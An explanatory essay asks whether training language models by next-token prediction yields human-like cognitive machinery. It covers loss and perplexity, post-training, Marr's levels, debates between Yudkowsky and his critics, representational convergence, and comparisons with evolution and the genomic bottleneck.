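# Does next-token prediction produce human-like cognitive machinery?

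## The training objective and what "human-like" could mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers give it most of its abilities through next-token prediction, adjusting it to assign high probability to whatever comes next in enormous amounts of text. Human minds were shaped by natural selection and by learning within a lifetime. Cognitive scientists, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether these two routes lead to similar machinery. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reject a common argument against any likeness, which is that models mostly reproduce memorised patterns because their training objective is so simple. Judging that dispute requires knowing exactly what the objective is and which likeness is at issue, since a model could be human-like in some senses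 but not others.

### From text to a number

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which is not how a linguist would divide it. Tokenizers tend to split other languages into more pieces than English. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

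Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

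The sentence "The dog barked." illustrates how such predictions are scored. It has four tokens, counting the full stop. The probabilities below are invented to give round numbers.

| True token | Probability, given what precedes it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| barked | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| . | 1/4 | 2 bits |

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) traces how psycholinguists came to use surprisal to predict reading effort. The prediction is that people take longer to read less expected words.

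The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal of the true tokens, here 16 bits over 4 tokens, or 4 bits per token. This is the number that training reduces. Perplexity is two to the power of the loss, here 16, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. If another model gave "barked" a probability of 1/2 and matched the first everywhere else, its loss would be 3.25 bits and its perplexity about 9.5. The notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the two extremes: a model that is certain of every token, and right, has a perplexity of 1, while one that guesses evenly over a vocabulary of V words has a perplexity of V. (Many papers use natural logarithms. The loss in the example is then 2.77 instead of 4, and the perplexity, now *e* to the power of the loss, is still 16.)

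These averages are taken over tokens, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models with very different tokenizers. Comparing models with people is harder still, because people do not read in tokens.

At a single position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the true token. Over a large body of text, the loss rewards getting the whole distribution right. If "all" follows a certain phrase three times in four and "the" follows it once in four, a model that outputs 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.81 bits there. A model that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 also ranks "all" first, but its average loss is 1.67 bits because it gives "the" too little probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that the average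 loss is the sum of the text's entropy, which measures its inherent unpredictability, and a divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. Training can reduce only the divergence. The target is therefore what people wrote, including their mistakes, and the loss has no separate term for truth.

### One training step

Training begins with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The network processes a passage and, at every position, outputs a probability distribution over the next token. The loss at each position is minus the log of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, how a slight change would affect the average loss. Gradient descent shifts each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on new text.

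The four-token example shows how the adjustment works. The last operation in the network turns a raw score for each token into a probability. Jurafsky and Martin give the scores as 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which yield probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the true token is "all", the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the model's probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for "all" and 0 for the rest. The slopes are therefore −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Subtracting each slope from its score raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64. Real training instead changes the weights that produce the scores, in much smaller steps and over a great deal of text. Training Llama 3.1 405B used more than 15 trillion tokens.

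After each prediction, the network continues from the true text, not its own guess. Teachers of the subject compare this to a game Claude Shannon used around 1950 to study the information content of English, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. The comparison omits how the player changes, which is the main part of training. The loss depends only on the probabilities the network assigns, not on how it arrives at them, so two networks with quite different internal workings have the same loss if their probabilities are the same.

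### Base models and post-trained models

This first phase, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but isn't necessarily helpful. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early base model produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

Developers fix this with further training, called post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the training raises the probability of the one that human or machine judges preferred. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and receives a reward for correct results.

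These stages depart from next-token prediction to different degrees. Instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it only to the response tokens, so it mainly changes the data. The preference and reward stages change the objective by rewarding output that a judge prefers or a checker accepts, whether or not anyone would have written it.

The assistants and agents that people use in 2026 are post-trained, so their behaviour is not evidence of what next-token prediction produces on its own. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues took sixteen models with published weights (some base, some instruction-tuned, some trained with reinforcement learning) and had them write out their reasoning on mathematics and science questions. They measured whether the right answer became more probable as the model's certainty about an answer increased. This link was not reliable in base models and was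 generally stronger in post-trained ones. A separate fine-tuning experiment showed it emerging during supervised training. Someone who had tested only post-trained models could easily have attributed the link to next-token prediction.

A post-trained model still outputs a distribution over tokens, one step at a time, so the phrase "it just predicts the next token" is true of its output format. But the phrase no longer fully describes what the training optimised.

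### Four possible explanations for a mechanism

Even in a base model, the objective is only one of four things that could account for whatever machinery is inside.

Human-like traits in a model could also come from the training data rather than the objective. People wrote most of the training text, and it reflects how they reason, remember and make mistakes. A model could pick up a human habit because the habit is common in the text, and a model trained on the same text with a different objective might learn it just as well.

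The architecture is the network's fixed layout, which determines what information can flow where. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which process a whole passage at once and let each position draw on all earlier ones. Older recurrent networks read in sequence and, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, had to compress everything they had read into a memory of fixed size. The two designs can favour different solutions even when trained on the same objective.

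The optimizer is the rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. For instance, a chapter on pretraining published by Manning uses the AdamW optimizer with the cross-entropy loss. Many settings of the weights may fit the training text about equally well, and the optimizer affects which one the network ends up with.

Comparisons between finished models rarely separate the four. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined three small models that psycholinguists often use. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next token, while RoBERTa learned to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. The next-token models came closer to the words that people supply when they complete a sentence. But the models also differ in their data and in details of architecture, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that any of these differences could explain the better match. To credit the objective, researchers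 would need to compare models that differ only in their objective.

### Marr's levels and the senses of "human-like"

Cognitive scientists' standard way to separate questions about an information-processing system is to use the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the three levels with bird flight: the aerodynamics that any flier must obey, the different patterns of flapping and soaring, and the muscles, bones and feathers. One algorithm can have many implementations. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives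 as examples Python code on a laptop, C++ on another computer and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Ku and colleagues place next-token prediction at the computational level because it is the problem that developers train the network to solve. Researchers who study the human mind have no such written objective to start from. The algorithmic level is harder. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know every matrix multiplication in a Transformer but still fail to predict many of its capabilities. A list of those multiplications doesn't explain how the model solves a problem, just as a list of nerve impulses wouldn't explain how a person does.

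With these levels in hand, one can pull apart four claims that the word "human-like" tends to run together.

- The model produces the same outputs and errors as people. Equal scores are not enough for this, since two pupils with eight out of ten may have missed different questions.
- The model has the same representations, meaning that its internal states group and distinguish things as human minds do. One indirect test uses similarity ratings. Ku and colleagues report that people and GPT-3 both rate musical tones as less alike the further apart they are, except that tones an octave apart seem closer again, so that both sets of ratings trace out a helix.
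- The model follows the same step-by-step algorithm, going through the same intermediate results in the same order.
- The model went through the same course of learning: it acquired abilities in the order in which children do, from comparable experience, with similar mistakes along the way.

These senses of "human-like" fit Marr's three levels only loosely. Producing the same outputs belongs roughly to the computational level, but that level also covers why a system computes what it does, and a model and a person may give the same reply for different purposes. Representations and algorithms both belong to the algorithmic level. The course of learning has no obvious place, because the levels, as stated here, describe a system's current state and not how it developed. The debate is seldom about implementation, because chips and neurons plainly differ. Ku and colleagues add that the levels themselves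 are contested, and that neural networks blur the border between algorithm and implementation.

Two people can be alike in their outputs and representations but use different algorithms. To add 47 and 38, one person might work in columns, adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, for an answer of 85. Another might round 38 up to 40, add it to 47 to get 87, and subtract 2. Both think in decimal digits, and if both are careful, they will agree on every sum.

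A person's errors and timing reveal which method they used. A person who forgets the carry in the column method says 75, while one who rounds and forgets to subtract the 2 says 87. The column method takes longer when there are more carries, and the rounding method takes longer when the numbers are far from a multiple of ten. Psychologists cannot observe a mental procedure directly, so they rely heavily on error patterns and reaction times.

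An electronic circuit that adds in binary with carries (101111 + 100110 = 1010101) shares the column method with people who add in columns, but not the decimal digits. Two people who both add in columns may have learned differently, one through drill and the other through years of counting on fingers. How language models add is a separate empirical question, which researchers investigate by tracing computations inside the network.

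*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to published commentaries on language models and linguistics, reports that several commentators objected that a match with human behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the algorithm behind it. If two algorithms would both produce a behaviour, observing it in a person or a machine does little to show which one is responsible. This also affects what psychologists can conclude about people, since they have long inferred from human behaviour that the mind manipulates symbols by rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this behaviour is now weaker evidence about people, because neural networks behave similarly without such rules built in.

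Buxó-Lugo and colleagues looked for such a gap in real models. They used 3,085 sentences with the last word missing, for which earlier researchers had collected human completions. GPT-2 and Pythia gave these completions very similar probabilities (a correlation of 0.92), though the best correlation with the human frequencies was only about 0.45. The team then applied each model's final read-out step to its earlier layers to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In Pythia, the probability of the human completions rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 much of the change came at the last layer. Hardly any of the top guesses from Pythia's early layers were real words, whereas many of GPT-2's were real words throughout.

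So two models with the same kind of objective and nearly the same outputs seem to produce those outputs in different ways, though how different is less clear. GPT-2 uses one table of numbers both to read tokens in and to write predictions out, while Pythia uses a separate table for each. The researchers attribute Pythia's early non-words to that design, so some of the contrast may come from how well the read-out step suits the early layers rather than from what those layers compute.

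## Arguments about what the prediction task demands

A model's outputs alone may not reveal its algorithm, but the task it learned could narrow the possibilities, because predicting text well may require particular kinds of machinery. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the common argument that models can't become more capable than the people whose text they learn to imitate. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, but he used it for next-token models in general.) He also claimed that a system that predicts text very well would probably not think as people do. His critics mostly accept his rejection of the first argument but dispute this second claim.

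### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author picks 53 and 59, multiplies them and types "3127, 53, 59". A model that has read only "3127" has to factor it before it can give "53" a high probability. A four-digit number is easy to factor, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long. His other example is a page of hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. If each hash comes before its text, the model has to work out the text from the hash, while the author only had to calculate the hash from the text.

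Yudkowsky argued that ordinary text is full of milder cases in which predicting the text is harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports how an experiment turned out, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a passage, while the model has to predict each token of it in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The model also has to work out which mistakes a writer will make, which the writer doesn't have to do. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who plays a real person and reproduces that person's errors without being prone to them herself.

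So being as intelligent as the writers is not enough to predict what they wrote, and a model can keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the human level. Yudkowsky added that because the task is different from being human, and harder, he would be surprised if models came to think as humans do in order to solve it.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formalizes the factoring example using sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are…", followed by two large primes. A program that picks the primes first can quickly produce such sentences with exactly the right frequencies. If factoring is as hard as mathematicians believe, no efficient model that writes token by token can do the same, because having it complete the sentence would factor m. For large enough numbers, the model's distribution has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true one, on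 a scale where 1 means no overlap.

This confirms the asymmetry, but it also means that the loss can reward an ability that no amount of training will produce. Cases where prediction requires more than generation did, but a model can still learn it, are more interesting. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) starts from an example by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. The writer may have chosen the murderer first and invented clues to fit, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues.

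They built a small version of this with random sequences made from eight symbols. A program drew up eight sets of odds for the next symbol, one for each possible preceding symbol, and used them to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers gave a model only some of the sets and trained it to predict the sequence. The best strategy is to use the given odds where they apply and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The model's final loss matched the loss of that strategy. It had learned to estimate unknown odds, although the program that generated the data never did so.

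In a second experiment, the model received a row of 32 bits with some missing and had to predict the result of applying a fixed rule to the full row four times. The compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as it would if the model tried every way of filling them in.

### Comparing the task with being human

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that human ability is not the upper limit for text prediction, but denied that this makes the task different from what people do. He replied that brains partly work to reduce their errors in predicting sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a mental model of what huge numbers of particle collisions would produce. Predicting sensory input perfectly, he argued, would require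 understanding nearly everything in the observable universe.

For Kulveit, the differences that matter are in the data each system predicts, its architecture and the limits on its resources. These differences could push a model towards human ways of thinking or away from them. Kulveit argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process behind it. If a pupil forgets the carry and writes 75 for 47 + 38, the most efficient way to predict that answer may be to add in columns and drop the carry. Trying to foresee each random slip, however, would waste a system's limited resources.

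Yudkowsky answered that he had not compared text prediction with every possible description of what a brain does. He had meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task." Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that nobody can rank two tasks by difficulty without specifying how well a system must perform each one. Predicting the retina's activity perfectly and predicting the internet perfectly are both limitlessly hard. Predicting the retina's activity well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but that compares an ordinary standard with an unreachable one. Under realistic standards, the commenter argued, neither task ranks above the other, because people would fail to predict text at GPT-4's level and GPT-4 would fail at living as a person.

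Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching human performance at the task humans face.

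Yudkowsky eventually said that *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* was aimed only at the claim that imitation imposes a ceiling, and he agreed that the broader comparison of tasks would be false. This leaves his remark that models think differently from humans with less support than it first seems to have. A reviewer of the post pointed out that this conclusion should depend on whether the models' task is different, not on how difficult it is. The same reviewer noted that the title goes further than the argument, which shows that the training task is prediction but doesn't settle what the trained system is.

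### How strongly the loss rewards hard predictions

Whether training actually produces the abilities that Yudkowsky described depends partly on how much they lower the loss. Write P for the true distribution of the text and Q for the model's. Then

average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

Here H(P) is the text's entropy, and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the part of the loss that training can reduce. The divergence is zero only if Q equals P. In the earlier example of "all" and "the", the entropy is 0.81 bits, so the model with a loss of 1.67 bits had a divergence of 0.86 bits.

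The loss in Yudkowsky's examples divides differently between entropy and divergence. Once "3127" appears in the text, its factors are certain, so the entropy is zero and all the loss is divergence. He also imagines a person making up nonsense words and a mind that could give the next one a probability of 20%. If nothing in the preceding text determines the word, most of the loss is entropy, which no predictor can remove. The outcome of an experiment falls between these cases because it depends partly on known theory and partly on facts missing from the preceding text.

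Entropy doesn't measure how much computation a prediction needs. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, showed this by training the same kind of network on the same text twice, once to predict the next token and once to predict the previous one. A text has the same entropy in both directions, so any gap between the losses must come from the divergence. In all eight languages they tried, the same information was harder to learn backwards. In natural-log units, the English loss was 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards (a gap of 0.76%), and the French loss was 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards (2.65%). These gaps are small, but they grew as the models were given longer stretches of text.

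Suppose that a new mechanism raises the probability of a hard token from 0.1 to 0.9. The surprisal falls by 3.17 bits, from 3.32 to 0.15. If one token in 10,000 is of this kind, the average loss falls by about 0.0003 bits per token. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an English loss of about 4.2 bits per token, so the reduction would be less than 0.01%. Raising the probability of one token in ten from 0.50 to 0.51 would lower the loss nine times as much.

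The pressure towards the hard skill is weak, but it doesn't vanish, because training sets are so large. One in 10,000 of 15 trillion tokens is still 1.5 billion tokens. Each of those tokens also has a strong effect on the weights when it comes up, since the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −0.9, compared with −0.1 for a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.9. A mechanism that helps predict many kinds of token lowers the loss on all of them. But a network of limited size has to divide its capacity among everything that lowers the loss.

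People judge models on a very different selection of tokens from the one the training loss covers. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it predicts "Kenya" next, while the loss gives equal weight to predicting "rainy" after "It was a". Human and model scores on the full prediction task, which a later section covers, are therefore a poor guide to performance on the skills people care about, and performance on those skills is a poor guide to the scores.

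The success of current systems doesn't show how far prediction alone can go, because their developers also trained them with reinforcement learning. Some systems of 2026 outperform human experts at particular tasks, but reinforcement learning can exceed human level without any human text. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules of its games, with no human data, and became superhuman at them. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought that the question of what a pure text predictor could do was already academic in 2024. That seems right for predicting what products can do, but the question still matters to anyone who wants to attribute a mechanism to the prediction objective.

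### Learning from the steps that people write down

Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write or *via* predicting what a person would write. The loss function does not determine which. He suggested asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from having learned the steps people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. He expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model also picks up a lot of tacit knowledge about news that no single reader has. A near-perfect predictor would have almost no use for human steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before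 that point.

This is a fairly direct route to a human-like algorithm, though only at the level of the written steps. A model that writes out a long division follows the schoolbook procedure from line to line, even if the network computes each token in some other way. The model learns the procedure from the training text, and might have learned it equally well under a different objective. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Kulveit expected current models to contain both algorithms picked up from human writing and algorithms found independently because they help with prediction.

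A commenter called titotal used chess to illustrate the limits of learning from human examples. Titotal argued that an advanced model trained on every human game and no computer games would become excellent at predicting how a champion plays, but would still lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If game records name the winner first, he argued, a good enough predictor could play better than any person once a user tells it that White wins. Titotal conceded that such a model might beat the best human but thought it would still be matching patterns in human games.

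The order of a text changes what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games with either the moves first or the resulting board first. When the board comes first, predicting the moves requires working out how the game reached that position. After further training, the board-first models did about as well as the moves-first models on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. The experiment supports Shlomi's premise that predicting what comes next can be a different task when the same facts come in a different order, but it doesn't test his claim about superhuman play.

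### Simulators and the characters they produce

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the term "simulator" for any model trained with a predictive loss on unlabelled data, whether text, images or game states, a definition that commenters quoted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Such a model learns a rule for how a sequence is likely to continue, and a program can use that rule to generate a story, an argument or a conversation. Janus called the people and things that appear in the generated text simulacra and compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a person pursuing a goal and a falling rock, but they don't have the person's goals or the rock's shape.

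On this reading, a model can write as a careless pupil and then as a mathematician without being either, so evidence that a character reasons like a human is weak evidence about the system that produces the character. A commenter in the same discussion quoted Cleo Nardo, who drew a related distinction between the network, which does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the process of running it repeatedly on its own output. The repeated process can carry out far more complex computations than a single pass.

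Yudkowsky ends his post by denying that GPTs are simulators, although one commenter saw no real conflict, since sampling a predictor's output produces a simulation. The disagreement about how prediction works is more substantive. Yudkowsky doubted that a predictor first becomes the speaker and then speaks. He argued that working out exactly who is talking would be harder than predicting the word, and that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip does so without behaving like flint. Christiano agreed that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a bad description, even if much of a model's ability comes from copying human thought processes.

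### The training process and the thoughts it produces

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares janus's vocabulary with that of predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In this comparison, the simulator corresponds to the brain's generative model, and the predictive loss corresponds to the prediction error that the brain reduces. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used the same parallel in a broader argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He objected to the phrase "just a next-token predictor" on the grounds that it confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

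Alexander distinguishes the processes that shape a brain from the thinking that the brain does. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and the genome gave people learning algorithms. He considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. It adjusts the brain to predict the next piece of sensory input, and the adjusted brain contains knowledge and habits of thought. In his comparison with AI, companies correspond to evolution, next-token prediction to predictive coding, and the trained network to the adjusted brain. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child who later does a sum isn't thinking about the teacher's next word, still less about reproduction. Similarly, a monk can choose celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for having children.

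Training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule out reasoning. The objective describes how training changed the weights, and a network may lower its loss by adding numbers or keeping track of a story. Alexander cites a study of how Claude, Anthropic's model, predicts line breaks. Researchers found that it counts characters using an elaborate geometric method.

The argument gives weaker support to the claim that models think like people. If the objective doesn't determine the thoughts, two systems that both learned by prediction may still think quite differently. Alexander believes that a model's inner workings, described abstractly, are probably a world-model like a person's, though he allows for differences in the algorithms that follow from what each system had to predict. That belief needs separate support. Neuroscientists also still debate how much of the brain's activity predictive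 coding explains, and Alexander calls its resemblance to next-token training close but not exact.

### Do good predictors converge?

The difficulty of the task might provide separate support. In 2024, the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that solve a harder task are more likely to be similar in important respects. They offered it to explain why networks trained on demanding tasks, such as recognising objects, come to resemble parts of the brain.

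Their version was informal and had no precise measure of difficulty or of the number of solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical version for minimal networks, which are roughly those with no more machinery than the task needs. An earlier result had shown that if two minimal systems perform nearly perfectly on the same tasks, their internal states can be translated into each other, but the translation could be arbitrarily complicated. The new theorems show that for common types of network the translation is linear, so each unit's activity in one network is a weighted sum of activities in the other. Researchers usually fit linear maps like these when they compare networks with brains.

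Yudkowsky's argument and the contravariance principle thus lead to opposite conclusions about hard tasks. The two are compatible, though, because the principle concerns only systems that solve the same task to the same standard. If human abilities are not enough to solve text prediction, the principle gives no reason to expect models to resemble people, and better models could become more like one another but less like people. The theorems are also limited because nobody has shown that large language models are minimal.

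Huh and colleagues, also in 2024, proposed the more sweeping Platonic representation hypothesis. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Images, texts and sounds are partial records of one underlying world. Each additional task rules out some ways of representing that world, and larger networks tend more strongly towards simple solutions. As models improve, their representations should therefore converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Brains face the same world, so they might share that model too.

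Huh and colleagues reported that more capable models increasingly place the same items close together. The strength of this support for the hypothesis depends on the measure. One kind counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. These measures can give different results because two models can share nearest neighbours but differ in how far apart they place more distant items.

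Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that a model's size and combining scores across layers can both inflate similarity. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate chance scores. After the correction, the upward trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours still grew with scale, meaning that models increasingly agreed on which items are close but not on how close they are.

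Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction alone can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The neighbour result holds up better, but it shows a much weaker kind of agreement than a shared model of reality.

Even real similarity between models may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA similarity of 0.864 for networks with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Training had made the models less alike, so much of their similarity probably came from the shared Transformer design. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an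 answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that a correlation between two models' internal states doesn't establish that either state represents anything. Establishing that would require looking at how the system uses the state to perform a task.

All of these comparisons are between models. A later section covers comparisons with brains, which have produced mixed results. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude from 25 studies that neither scale nor skill at next-word prediction fully accounts for the match between models and brains.

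Underdetermination is a problem for the convergence argument, because networks that work quite differently can have the same loss. Finzi and colleagues add that two models trained on different text can reach the same loss and still differ greatly in how well they handle new tasks, because the loss measures what remains unpredictable, not how much structure the model has learned. A harder task may reduce the number of possible mechanisms, but the theorems about unique solutions don't apply to real training, which stops far short of perfect prediction.

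In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells repeatedly updated by a simple rule, after many updates. With little compute, the most efficient models predicted the final state directly, apparently by learning which shapes form, how they travel and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, models that worked out every intermediate state suddenly became more efficient, probably because they had learned the rule. The better solution therefore depended on the available compute even though the data stayed the same, much as one would expect from Kulveit's reply. Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual because natural data rarely come from a short rule that a model could run. With natural data, they expect that more compute will usually lead a model to find more structure.

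## How evolution and human learning differ from model training

Scott Alexander likened next-token prediction to learning within a lifetime, and AI companies to evolution. Other writers liken the training run itself to evolution. Neither comparison fits well, because selection has shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a base model's training starts from random weights. Training has to do what evolution and experience do together in people, so it may produce different machinery.

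### Training as evolution and training as a lifetime

| | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | Reproductive success | Prediction of the senses, reward and more | Probability of the true next token |
| What stores the result | The genome | Connections between neurons | The network's weights |
| Size of the store | At most about 1 GB | About 100 trillion connections | 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 405B |
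| Where the data come from | The lives of countless ancestors | One person's experience | Text by a great many people |
| What the next learner receives | The genome, with small changes | Whatever teaching, imitation and writing convey | An exact copy of the weights |

Training resembles evolution in that both start with almost nothing and extract regularities from far more data than one life contains. They differ in what they reward. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, compares evolution to metalearning, a technique in which an outer loop of training improves how well a system learns in an inner loop. Let θ be the weights a learner starts with and L_t its loss on task t. In one popular algorithm, the learner takes one step of gradient descent on each task, which gives it the weights

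φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ),

where α is the size of the step. The outer loop then looks for the θ that makes the sum of the losses L_t(φ_t) as small as possible. What counts is the loss after learning, just as an animal's reproductive success depends on what it grows into. Pretraining minimises L(θ) itself, so it rewards what the network already knows.

Something like an inner loop appears in pretraining anyway. A model that picks up a pattern early in a passage can predict the rest of it better, as with the unknown odds in the experiment by Finzi and colleagues. The weights stay fixed during this in-context learning, and whatever the model picked up is gone when the passage ends.

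Model training is more like learning over a lifetime than like evolution in what it changes, because brains and networks both adjust their connections directly, often in response to a single error. But a child starts with an evolved brain and keeps learning for life, while a released model's weights normally stay fixed. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) concludes that training has to reproduce the results of both evolution and lifetime learning. He was writing about supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and suggested that "supervised evolution" would be an equally accurate, or inaccurate, name for it.

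### The genomic bottleneck

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on, and Zador calculated that the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. It has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each one of four and so carrying two bits, for a total of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 GB (Zador rounds up to 1 GB). A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Identifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador says the genome is too small by six orders of magnitude or more. His figures give a factor of about 500,000, which is slightly less but supports the same conclusion.

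The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome can specify each connection, and the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. A mammal's genome can supply only rules for growing a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can cover any number of neurons. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up an entire grid.

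Such rules can still produce elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. More often, the inherited part is a framework that experience fills in. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus start to respond to particular places, forming a mental map. The tendency to form this map is innate, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings.

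Zador suggests that the bottleneck also acts as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data. Short rules have to apply widely, and the auditory cortex is wired much like the visual cortex. He notes that the genome could have been larger, since one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of the human genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models evolution and learning as two nested loops joined by a link that carries little information. The results suggest that this link steers the system towards simple, reusable circuit patterns.

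Pretraining has no comparable bottleneck. Every update acts directly on the weights and carries over in full to the next step. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, about a thousand times the capacity of the genome. A model can therefore store facts and special cases that no genome could pass on. Its closest equivalent to a genome is its architecture, which engineers can describe in a few pages. Zador's example is the convolutional network for images, whose restricted wiring uses the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. But engineers choose an architecture because it works well on their hardware and data, and nothing ensures that it gives a network the same biases as a human infant.

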